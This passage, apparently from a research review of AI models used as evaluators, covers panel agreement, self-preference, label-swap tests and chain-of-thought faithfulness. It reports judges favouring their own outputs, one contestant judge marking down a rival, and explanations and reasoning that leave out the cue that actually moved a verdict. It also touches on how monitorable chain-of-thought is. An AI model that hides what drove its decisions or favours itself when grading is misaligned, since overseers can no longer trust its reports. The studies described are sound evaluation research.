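The overlap was larger where Jev was most confident. On seven other datasets, which people had mostly rated on graded scales, the three judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with an expected 50.3%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%.

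The median of the three judges' ratings was never more accurate than the best single judge in this comparison, and it was much less accurate on essays by English learners. On those essays, Gemini matched the human rating 30% of the time and the other two judges about 15%. The weaker judges often outvoted Gemini, so the median matched the human rating only 17% of the time.

Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. One criterion was met if the reply used a given fact. In several cases there was no fact to use, yet the raters marked the criterion as met. In one of these cases, all three raters marked it as met, while Jev and the three judges all marked it as not met. The judges seem to have read the criterion correctly, but their answers count as errors in the comparison.

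The evidence on ordinary preferences is thinner but similar. In *LLMAdBench*, a vote among eight judges matched human choices only about half the time, and its score was within 0.3 percentage points of the best single judge's in each of two settings. Pairs of judges agreed with each other on 69% to 73% of comparisons, far more often than they agreed with people.

### Agreement among judges when people disagree

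Human ratings are sometimes too noisy to show whether judges who agree with one another are right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts. Three senior law students then compared its reasoning with the court's own and scored each step for comprehensiveness from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the reasoning in the same way.

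The judges agreed with one another far more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7. Raina and colleagues conclude that such judges are "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation".

The students' ratings had an alpha of only 0.09, although 87% of them were within one point of each other. Most scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation for the students to agree about. With an alpha this low, one student's scores are a poor guide to which assessments another student would rate higher, and averaging three students' scores removes only part of that noise.

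A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's scores, the standard Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of a three-student average at:

(3 × 0.09) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

Even a judge that perfectly captured what the students had in common would be expected to have a correlation of at most about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, with an average that noisy. Against that ceiling, GPT-5.5's 0.33 is fair and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. Both comparisons are approximate because there are so few raters and cases.

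The study therefore shows that agreement among judges cannot replace a check against people, but it doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Their scores may reflect a shared bias, or differences that the students missed. The judges also agreed on only some criteria. On conciseness, their alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11. The ranking of the three prompts is more secure, because every student and every judge ranked the prompt written by a legal expert first. Deciding whether these judges can replace law students would require more raters per case, or assessments that differ more in quality.

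### Diluting self-preference

Panels should do better against self-preference, because unrelated judges have no reason to share a judge's bias towards its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Among answers that broke an instruction, they compared how often a judge passed its own with how often it passed those from unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to including good judges, and less to the variety of families.

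*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a larger reduction in a test where models compared human-written résumés with ones they had written themselves. Adding two very small Llama models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 30%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 79% to 23%. Even if both extra judges voted at random, the panel would follow GPT-4o 75% of the time and overrule it 25% of the time, which would halve any preference it had. The small models reduced self-preference by more than half, but that doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate.

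Dilution also fails when too many of the judges are contestants. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientific tasks, used three judges, two of which were also being ranked. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was alone in ranking itself first. It gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. That low score lowers Claude Opus 5's average by about 0.6 points, to 7.61, but barely affects the median, which is 8.15. A median can't help if most of the panel has a stake in the result, however, and *K-Bench* recommends excluding contestants or adding enough neutral judges to outnumber them.

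A panel's results also depend on which companies made its judges. *Who Judges Matters* tested four families of open models and found that each family's answers got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the results, compared with a panel that represented all four equally. Favouritism may not explain all of this, since judges also differ in other ways.

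To avoid family bias, *CoEval* (2026) drops every judge from the same company as the model under test. This changed no score by more than 0.016 and left every ranking the same, so the original panel seems to have had little family bias.

### What a unanimous or split vote shows

Many users treat the vote count as a measure of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the usual convention for three judges, in which a unanimous verdict is high-confidence and a two-to-one verdict medium-confidence.

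Kohli's results support the direction of that rule but not the certainty it suggests. On MNLI, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where they all agreed, and on 63.1% of the rest. If the judges had voted independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong, but about one in eleven was.

These figures also show how much human review of split votes could help. The panel made about 280 errors, roughly 250 of them on split items. If people reviewed all 681 split items and always found the right answer, only about 30 errors would remain. But those items make up 68% of the data, and reviewing a random 68% would catch about 190 errors. Split votes are therefore a useful but fairly weak guide to where the errors are.

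A smaller panel splits on fewer cases, so there is less to review. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check individual claims in answers about office documents. Each pair of judges disagreed on 11% to 22% of the claims. With yes-or-no verdicts, this implies that the three were split on 22% to 28% of the claims. On *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise risks, unanimous verdicts from five judges matched the reference label 97.7% of the time. Where only a majority agreed, no single judge matched the label in more than 60.7% of cases. If the panel's verdicts helped to set those labels, the 97.7% partly measures the panel's agreement with itself.

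A split may also reflect a difference in taste, which one more opinion won't settle. *JudgeProfile* (2026) describes a comparison in which seven people agreed on which response had more of each of three qualities but divided evenly over which was better. Sending such a case to a single reviewer would hide that division.

The more serious limitation is that model judges can agree when human experts disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, one gave scores of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. None of the 26 models that marked the same answers consistently gave scores of 1 to 2. A panel drawn from these models would be unlikely to reveal that a qualified examiner might fail such an answer.

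Reviewing only the split votes cannot catch a mistake that every judge makes. An experimenter who relies on a panel should therefore also have people review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If the reviewers reject 9 out of 100, the panel's unanimous verdicts are about as reliable as those of Kohli's nine judges on MNLI.

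## Whether an explanation reports what moved the verdict

The same influence can sway every judge on a panel without any of them mentioning it. Reading more explanations won't reveal it, because a judge can nearly always find something true to praise in the response it chose. A researcher can instead introduce an influence deliberately and check whether the judge's explanation mentions it.

### Swapping a label

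The basic test changes a cue while keeping the prompt and both responses fixed. Suppose the judge sees responses X and Y with labels saying that an expert wrote X and an unknown author wrote Y. The researcher swaps the labels and asks again. If the judge chooses X the first time and Y the second, the labels decided at least one of the verdicts, since nothing else changed. If neither explanation mentions the authors, at least one explanation has left out a cause.

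Perhaps only one of the explanations is at fault. Suppose the judge would choose X without any labels because X is clearer. When X has the expert label, "X is clearer" may be a complete explanation. When Y has the label and the judge switches to Y, an explanation that praises only Y's content omits the label, which changed the verdict. A third run without labels helps show which explanation is at fault.

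This reasoning assumes that the judge would give the same verdict again on an identical prompt, which is not always true. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each prompt twice before adding any cues. On a varied set of user requests, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated 98.2% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated 90.7%. They therefore measure a cue's effect as an excess:

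excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on plain repetition

If a label appeared to change 12% of each judge's verdicts, the excess would be about 10 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol but only 3 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The correction can reverse which model looks more robust. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models like Jev, which write no text and rarely contradict themselves. The typical model of this kind looked more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when judged by raw changes, but in only three when judged by the excess.

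The subtraction works for a set of pairs, but it can't show which verdicts the cue changed. To show that a particular explanation omits a cause, the researcher has to run both versions of that comparison repeatedly and find that the verdict consistently follows the label.

### Author and date labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran the swap test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the creative-writing benchmark LitBench. Below each pair they added sentences such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and dated the other response to 1950. Other labels attributed the responses to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

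GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The same swap lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 58% to 42%. Moving an expert label from the first answer to the second, with the other answer labeled "unknown", lowered GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first from 62% to 44%. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation, and both credited the winning response with qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

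The same three researchers and two colleagues then extended the test to six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Verdict shift is the difference in how often the judge chooses the first response under the two labellings, so GPT-4o's 72% and 42% give a shift of 30 points. Cue acknowledgment is the share of explanations that mention the label. These are the results for date labels with five of the judges:

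| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Acknowledgment | Shift, stories | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the dates. All six judges are from 2024 or 2025, and none is among today's leading models.

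The paper defines verdict shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but its tables give the net change. A net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 pairs flipped, and more did if some flipped the other way. The net figure is useful because the paper reports no repeat runs to measure random flips, and these tend to cancel, though not exactly. If 10 verdicts in 100 flipped at random, the net shift would typically be about 3 points from zero (√10 ≈ 3.2). GPT-4o's 6-point preference for factual answers labeled "human" over those labeled "language model" could therefore be chance, but its 30-point preference for recent dates is too large to be chance.

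The acknowledgment rate is also averaged over all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. This doesn't matter for GPT-4o, whose rate is zero. At least 30 pairs flipped, so at least about 30 of its 200 explanations left out a cause of the verdict.

Qwen3-235B's 57% is harder to interpret because the average doesn't show whether the model mentions the date when the date changes its verdict. About 114 of its 200 explanations mention the date and 86 do not. A 32-point shift requires at least 32 flipped pairs, which have 64 explanations. Anywhere from none to all of those 64 could mention the date.

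Its results for education labels on stories are clearer. Saying that one author was educated and the other uneducated shifted its verdicts by 74 points, but only 26 of the 200 explanations (13%) mentioned education. Even if each of those 26 belonged to a different flipped pair, at least 48 pairs flipped without either explanation mentioning education.

Some of these labels could be legitimate evidence. For example, a date of 1950 is a reason to distrust an answer about medicine. But if the judge preferred the newer answer because of its date, a faithful explanation would give the date as a reason, even if the preference is sensible.

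The prompt may have encouraged the judges to leave the label out of their explanations. For the factual answers, it asked them to consider correctness and clarity, then give their choice and a brief reason, so an explanation that covered only correctness and clarity did what the prompt asked. The experiments show that ordinary explanations can omit a label that moved the verdict, but not whether the same judges would have admitted its influence if asked directly.

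### Mentioning a cue without using it

A judge can also mention a cue that had little effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but the net shift in those verdicts was only 3 points. It may have noticed the labels without acting on them, or favoured one label on some pairs and the other on the rest, which a net figure would hide. No judge mentioned gender labels, and the shifts with those labels were small and inconsistent. If gender had no influence, leaving it out was correct. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher knows the cue had an effect.

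The same problem arises with the reasons that a model does give. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the statute, precedent or other authority behind each decision. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. When the researchers changed the authority, the decision changed in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in at most 22% of cases from the CaseHOLD benchmark. A decision can stay the same if other reasons support it, but a lawyer who assumed that it depended on the named authority would often have been wrong. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to frontier models used as judges.

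A researcher can test a stated reason by removing the feature it cites from the input and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such edits to test explanations of odd behaviour in language models. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The paper counts a claimed cause as real if the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is no more than 15 points.

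One reason GPT-4 gave for choosing GPT-3.5's etiquette answer was that it covered dress and language. A researcher could delete those two points from the answer and repeat the comparison many times, showing the answers in both orders. If GPT-4 still chose that answer as often as it did with the points included, they had made little difference, even though GPT-4's explanation described them accurately.

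### Judges from 2026

The label experiments above use older models. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, provide evidence on newer ones, using a cue inside the response. They took 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document, and made a copy of each that added source titles and other citation-style formatting without changing the substance. They then counted how often the judges' explanations contained words about sources or citations:

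| Judge | Chose the cited copy | Mentioned sources when choosing it | Mentioned sources when declaring a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 100% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 100% | 15.6% |

Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. These judges always mentioned sources when they chose the cited copy, whereas GPT-4o never mentioned the dates. But GPT-5.5 mentioned sources almost as often when it declared a tie, so a mention is very weak evidence of which verdict it gave. The cited copy won about 86% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, and the share was the same among those whose explanations mention sources. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, the cited copy won 47% of all verdicts but about 85% of those whose explanations mention sources. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the difference between perceiving a cue and using it.

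When parts of the formatting were tested separately, GPT-5.5 chose the marked copy 58.8% of the time with source titles alone, but chose the plain answer 83.8% of the time with the evidence text alone. These results support the judges' explanation that sources mattered and make a general preference for longer answers an unlikely cause.

Judges may mention citations more often than dates because a citation is part of the response and a respectable reason to prefer it, whereas a date label is outside the response and the prompt gives the judge no reason to discuss it. But the two studies used different models, so the newer judges might report more of what influences their verdicts in general.

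Some labels also have less effect than they used to. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the open model Qwen3.8-27B). They counted an effect as a bias only if adding the cue clearly changed over 5 more verdicts per 100 than simply repeating the comparison did. By that standard, neither the name of a famous model nor a claim that most people preferred one answer biased any of the five. Emotional tone still affected them, as did an invented citation added to the better answer. The tests did not cover date or expert labels, so they don't show whether newer models share GPT-4o's preference for recent dates.

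Letting a judge gather its own evidence doesn't necessarily prevent such effects. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database had to assess whether an AI agent had moved its contents correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When the prompt included a false note attributed to an expert, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but gave a failing score of 0.70. The judge reported the rows accurately both times, so that finding can't account for the lower score.

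### Locking the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested a way to stop judges from fitting their reasons to a verdict. It used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges, so its results are weak evidence of how often a frontier judge would do this. In most of the experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same content written by the same model, so the right verdict was a tie.

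The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the source. The judges saw the summaries under five conditions: no labels, the "true" labels, swapped labels, a credible but uninformative badge, and swapped labels followed by the "true" ones. For two paraphrases by one model, neither set of labels is accurate.

The protocol, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

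1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. The judge uses them alone to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The judge adds up the scores, gives its verdict, and justifies it with reference to the notes.

With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the true labels replaced the swapped ones. Under the protocol, they changed 5% to 22%. They still changed 76% to 82% with a prompt that named the same four criteria but did not lock the notes, so naming the criteria was not enough.

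The protocol almost guarantees some of this improvement, because the scores have to come from notes the judge has already written, so labels that arrive later can have little effect. But the judge can see the first set of labels while it writes the notes, and an early preference could influence which passages it quotes. Locking the notes prevents the judge from changing its evidence afterwards, but doesn't show that the evidence moved the verdict.

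Judges using the protocol declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the near-equal pairs when there were no labels, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. Ties were correct for these pairs, but a judge that always declared a tie would never change its verdict when the labels changed.

Zhao and colleagues show how a different remedy can go wrong. They used pairs in which human annotators had mostly agreed that one answer was better supported. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 always chose the better answer. When told to declare a tie unless one answer was more correct, it chose the better answer only 2% of the time. They then tried a two-step method, in which the judge first turned each answer into a fixed record of its claims and reasoning, without source labels, and then compared the records. This brought the rate back up to 99%, at more than five times the cost. They acknowledge that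 the first step may already do part of the judging, which is also a concern with locked notes.

The headline figures in *Faithful or Fabricated?* overstate the evidence that labels caused the changes under the ordinary prompt. The paper gives no confidence intervals or repeated runs. It measures the influence of labels as the share of all movement in the verdicts that goes towards the summary the labels favour. With the ordinary prompt, every judge scored 1.00 when the "true" labels favoured the first summary, but about 0 when the exchanged labels favoured the second. A judge that followed labels should score highly both times. These results would also fit a judge that leans towards the first summary whenever labels are present. Because the measure is a share, a rise from 50% to 51% in choices of the first summary could produce a score of 1.00.

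The changes after the reveal can't all be due to labels either. Without labels, judges with the ordinary prompt chose each summary 45% to 55% of the time, and the exchanged labels did not make them choose the second more often. If they also rarely declared ties when labels were present, they chose the second summary at most about 55% of the time before the reveal, so at most about 55% of verdicts could have switched to the first. But at least 76% of verdicts changed, so at least about 21% must have switched from the first summary to the second, against the revealed labels. Some judges may have changed their verdicts simply because they had to answer again after a correction. Asking again without new labels would have tested this.

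The paper's figures for how much the explanations changed are also doubtful. It compares explanations for the same pair, with and without misleading labels, when the verdict stayed the same. The formula is:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for texts that a program represents as identical in meaning, and typically around 0 or higher for unrelated texts. The paper reports average drifts of 0.75 to 0.81, which would require similarities of −0.50 to −0.62. Two explanations of one verdict on the same summaries should not be less alike than unrelated texts. The drifts of 0.08 to 0.28 in the paper's tests of padding and confident tone are plausible, but the high values probably come from an error or a different formula. The high values are therefore poor evidence that judges rewrote their explanations to suit the labels.

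### The same problem in chain-of-thought

The swap test resembles earlier experiments on chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers, for example by making the correct option "A" in every worked example. The models' reasoning justified the biased answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, a team led by Yanda Chen at Anthropic put hints in the prompts of newer models trained to reason at length. The models often followed the hints, but their reasoning rarely mentioned them.

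Whether a judge writes its explanation before or after its verdict may not matter much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found no clear advantage for chain-of-thought over explanations written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help others predict the models' behaviour, and found the same when they used the models' reasoning instead. More reasoning brought only limited improvement.

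Where a cue appears affects whether a model reports it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models received a question, for example about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's political views. This information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw material such as Slack messages. Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

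Every model reported this more often when the information was explicit, and more often when it was in the user's message than in a tool result. The difference between the message and the tool result ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. If judges behave the same way, they will be less likely to mention a comment about the author when it is in a retrieved document than when it is in the prompt.

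Gema and colleagues' method also avoids the main weakness of the acknowledgment rates for judges. They count only answers that follow the cue, and only questions on which the model took no firm position without it. They then calculate:

unreported influence = share of answers that follow the cue × share of those that do not report it

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those don't report it, unreported influence is 20%. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the difference in unreported influence between tool results and user messages by at most 7 percentage points. A study of judges could use a similar measure by counting the pairs whose verdict flips when the labels are swapped, then calculating the share of those pairs in which neither explanation mentions the labels.

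Evidence on the leading models is mixed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's internal audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. GPT-6 Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. A newer judge may therefore not report its reasons more faithfully than an older one.

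Davies and Bearman add that a cue test catches only one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which the model justifies an answer it had already settled on. The reasoning text can also help the model compute an answer without describing that computation, or carry information in a form that people can't read. A judge that mentioned every label that influenced its verdict could still be unfaithful in these other ways.

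### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful. Any short account of a large computation is incomplete, and the reasons it includes may still have contributed to the answer.

Three small models reproduced the usual result. When a hint changed an answer, their reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. When the reasoning that omitted the hint was replaced with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

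They also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following responses would mention the hint. If *c* of *n* such responses mention it, the chance is:

1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *n* − *c* that omit it) ÷ (ways to choose *k* from all *n*)

If 4 of 32 responses mention the hint, a reader who sees 8 of the 32 has a 70% chance of finding at least one mention. When the hint said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, the chance of finding a mention in 16 responses was almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, extra responses made little difference.

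This reply is a partial defense of judges' explanations. When GPT-4o called a response clearer, clarity may have contributed to its verdict even if the date label was decisive. The label could even have affected the verdict through the stated reason, since a judge told that an expert wrote a response might read it more charitably and so find it clearer. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could affect answers partly through reasoning that never mentioned them. In the label experiments, however, GPT-4o gave its choice before its reason, so the label cannot have influenced the verdict through the written reason.

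The reply is less useful to someone who needs to know about the label. A person comparing chatbots usually reads one explanation per verdict, so they will probably miss the label if only one explanation in eight would mention it. Author and date labels also look more like metadata than like a professor's advice, and more samples helped least with metadata hints. An explanation can reasonably omit minor influences, but when swapping two labels reverses a verdict, the label is the one factor known to have changed it.

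### What activations reveal

Researchers can also look inside the judge. A language model processes text by passing numbers called activations through a series of layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 41 open judges and replaced some of their activations with ones recorded on an altered version of the prompt. At the median, the replacement first reliably flipped the verdict 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict became readable from the activations only at about 91%. In a judge with 80 layers, those points would be around layers 46 and 73.

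These percentages measure depth in the network at the point where the judge is about to give its verdict, so they do not show that the judge decided before it wrote its explanation. Each new token goes through all the layers, and the model can draw on everything it has already written. If the explanation comes first, activations at layer 46 may already reflect it. An edit that flips the verdict shows only that the edited layer can influence it, and the decision may form gradually over many layers.

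The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict human choices from the judges' activations. On LLMBar's deceptive pairs, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human choices only 45.6% of the time. The classifier was right 84.6% of the time, and was still right 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. The activations therefore contained information about which response was better that the verdicts did not reflect. Jeong and colleagues saw something similar in written explanations, where judges often correctly described the flaw in the worse response and then chose that response anyway.

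Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that information is present in the activations, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two but not the third. The classifier was trained on human choices, so it may have found information that the judge did not use.

A faithful explanation has to report what the judge used, so these results alone cannot show whether a particular explanation is faithful, but they could support a more direct test. Mukherjee and Sitaram located internal pathways that carry position and length bias and were able to switch them off. A researcher could switch off the length pathway while a judge compares a padded answer with a concise one. If the judge had preferred the padded answer for being "more thorough" and now preferred the concise one, that would be good evidence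 that length had moved the original verdict and that the explanation had left it out.

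## Whether the reasons are sound, and whether readers can tell

A judge may give true reasons that support its verdict even when it doesn't report what caused that verdict. Readers can tell only by comparing the reasons with the two responses, which someone with hundreds of explanations to read will rarely do. Checking that the explanation fits the verdict is much quicker, but explanations of wrong verdicts usually pass that check too.

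### Explanations of wrong verdicts

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve AI judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then compared the same pairs. None of the judges was newer than 2025.

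The researchers showed 390 of the judges' explanations to people who could not see the request or the responses, and asked which verdict each explanation supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%, and mostly couldn't tell for the other 11%. They were good at the task, since they inferred the right verdict from 99% of 75 explanations written by people.

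The 2% adds little to the 87%, because an explanation can hardly support two verdicts at once. The more important finding is that the judges argued coherently for their mistakes. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, and its explanation supports its verdict in 95% of the cases where it is right (an assumed figure) and 87% of those where it is wrong. If an explanation fits its verdict, the chance that the verdict is right rises only from 70% to 72%. A mismatch is more informative. It raises the chance that the verdict is wrong from 30% to 53%, which is a reason to look again.

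The arguments themselves also pointed to the wrong verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues used a program to estimate which verdict each explanation implied, then hid any wording that stated a preference outright. The program still inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 59.0% of explanations and the correct one from 22.5%. It is less reliable than human readers, and agreed with them on 72% of explanations.

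"Wrong" here means that the verdict differed from one annotator's choice, which a second person had reviewed. Judges declared far fewer ties than the annotators did. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict, they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. An explanation of such a verdict can be true in every detail and still exaggerate how much the difference between the responses matters, so the 87% is not the share of explanations that contain false claims.

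An explanation's length and its consistency with the verdict were no better as guides to how well it matched human reasoning. Asking about each criterion separately raised the average length from 33 words to 65, but the explanations did not match human reasoning better overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations fitted its own verdicts most often, at 86.9%, above the 82.7% that the program measured for people's explanations and their own choices. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 70.9%, yet its explanations covered more of the human reasoning than any other judge's.

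The program estimated that explanations of correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the annotator's reasoning, while explanations of wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%. Mikhailov and colleagues suggest comparing a judge's reasons with a person's, but they did not check these estimates against human judgment.

### Matching a judge's reasons to a person's

Two explanations can use different words for the same point, or similar words for different ones, so comparing them as whole texts doesn't work well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare them one reason at a time. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written justifications, and proceeded as follows:

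1. GPT-5 splits each expert's justification into separate reasons. It drops vague remarks and repetitions, and keeps points that refer to something specific in a response. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven such reasons.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. Another model scores each pairing of a human reason with a judge's reason from 0 (missing, contradicted or too general) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence).
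4. A program finds the set of pairings with the highest total score, using each reason at most once. A sweeping claim such as "B follows the instructions better" therefore can't count as a match for several human reasons.
5. The total, divided by the number of human reasons, is the judge's score for that comparison.

In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a "count limit" of 100. The expert preferred response B and gave four reasons: A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. Three of o3's reasons matched the expert's, for a score of 75%. None of o3-mini's reasons matched; they were that B describes its ads as under 100 characters, uses emoji and labels each option.

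All of o3-mini's reasons are true, but the one about length is weak. It relies on B's own heading as evidence that B's ads are short enough, and faults A for not mentioning a character count. Counting the characters would have given a much better reason, because three of A's four ads run over 100.

Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini chose the expert's preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower than o3's. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Scores were nearly identical when a second model did the matching. On a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, the models ranked in a similar order (a correlation of 0.85).

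When a judge scores 40%, its unmatched reasons may still be sound, because a reason gets credit only if the expert also wrote it down. The judge is also limited to five reasons, so it can match at most 71% of an expert's seven. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would have given, so there is no human figure to compare with the 40%.

The score also doesn't penalize false reasons unless they take the place of good ones, because it counts how many human reasons the judge found. Suppose two judges each match three of an expert's four reasons and each give two more. If one judge's extra reasons are valid and the other's are invented, they still get the same score.

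Wang and colleagues call a judge "deceptively aligned" if it reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, that term usually means a model that hides its real goals to avoid correction, and there is no evidence of that here. It isn't even certain that o3-mini chose B because of the emoji, since the reasons it wrote may not have caused its verdict.

### Training judges on their reasons

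Developers often train judges by rewarding only the correct verdict. Wang and colleagues found that this made the explanations worse. Their model matched 25% of human reasons on the HelpSteer3 comparisons before this training and 21% after it.

After training, the share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other also rose, from 18% to 62%. An older example from Zheng and colleagues shows why such praise can be empty. Claude-v1 compared two answers about molecular biology that were identical except for padding in one. It preferred the padded answer partly because it named the person who coined the term "central dogma", although the other answer named the same person in an identical sentence.

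Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded the reasons as well:

reward = average precision × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Average precision measures how many of the human reasons the judge found and how near the top of its list it put them. At each matching reason, the program calculates what share of the judge's reasons up to that point in the list have matched. It then adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of human reasons.

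Suppose the expert gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match. The average precision is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or 0.16. Starting with irrelevant points therefore lowers the judge's reward, and a wrong verdict reduces it to zero. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

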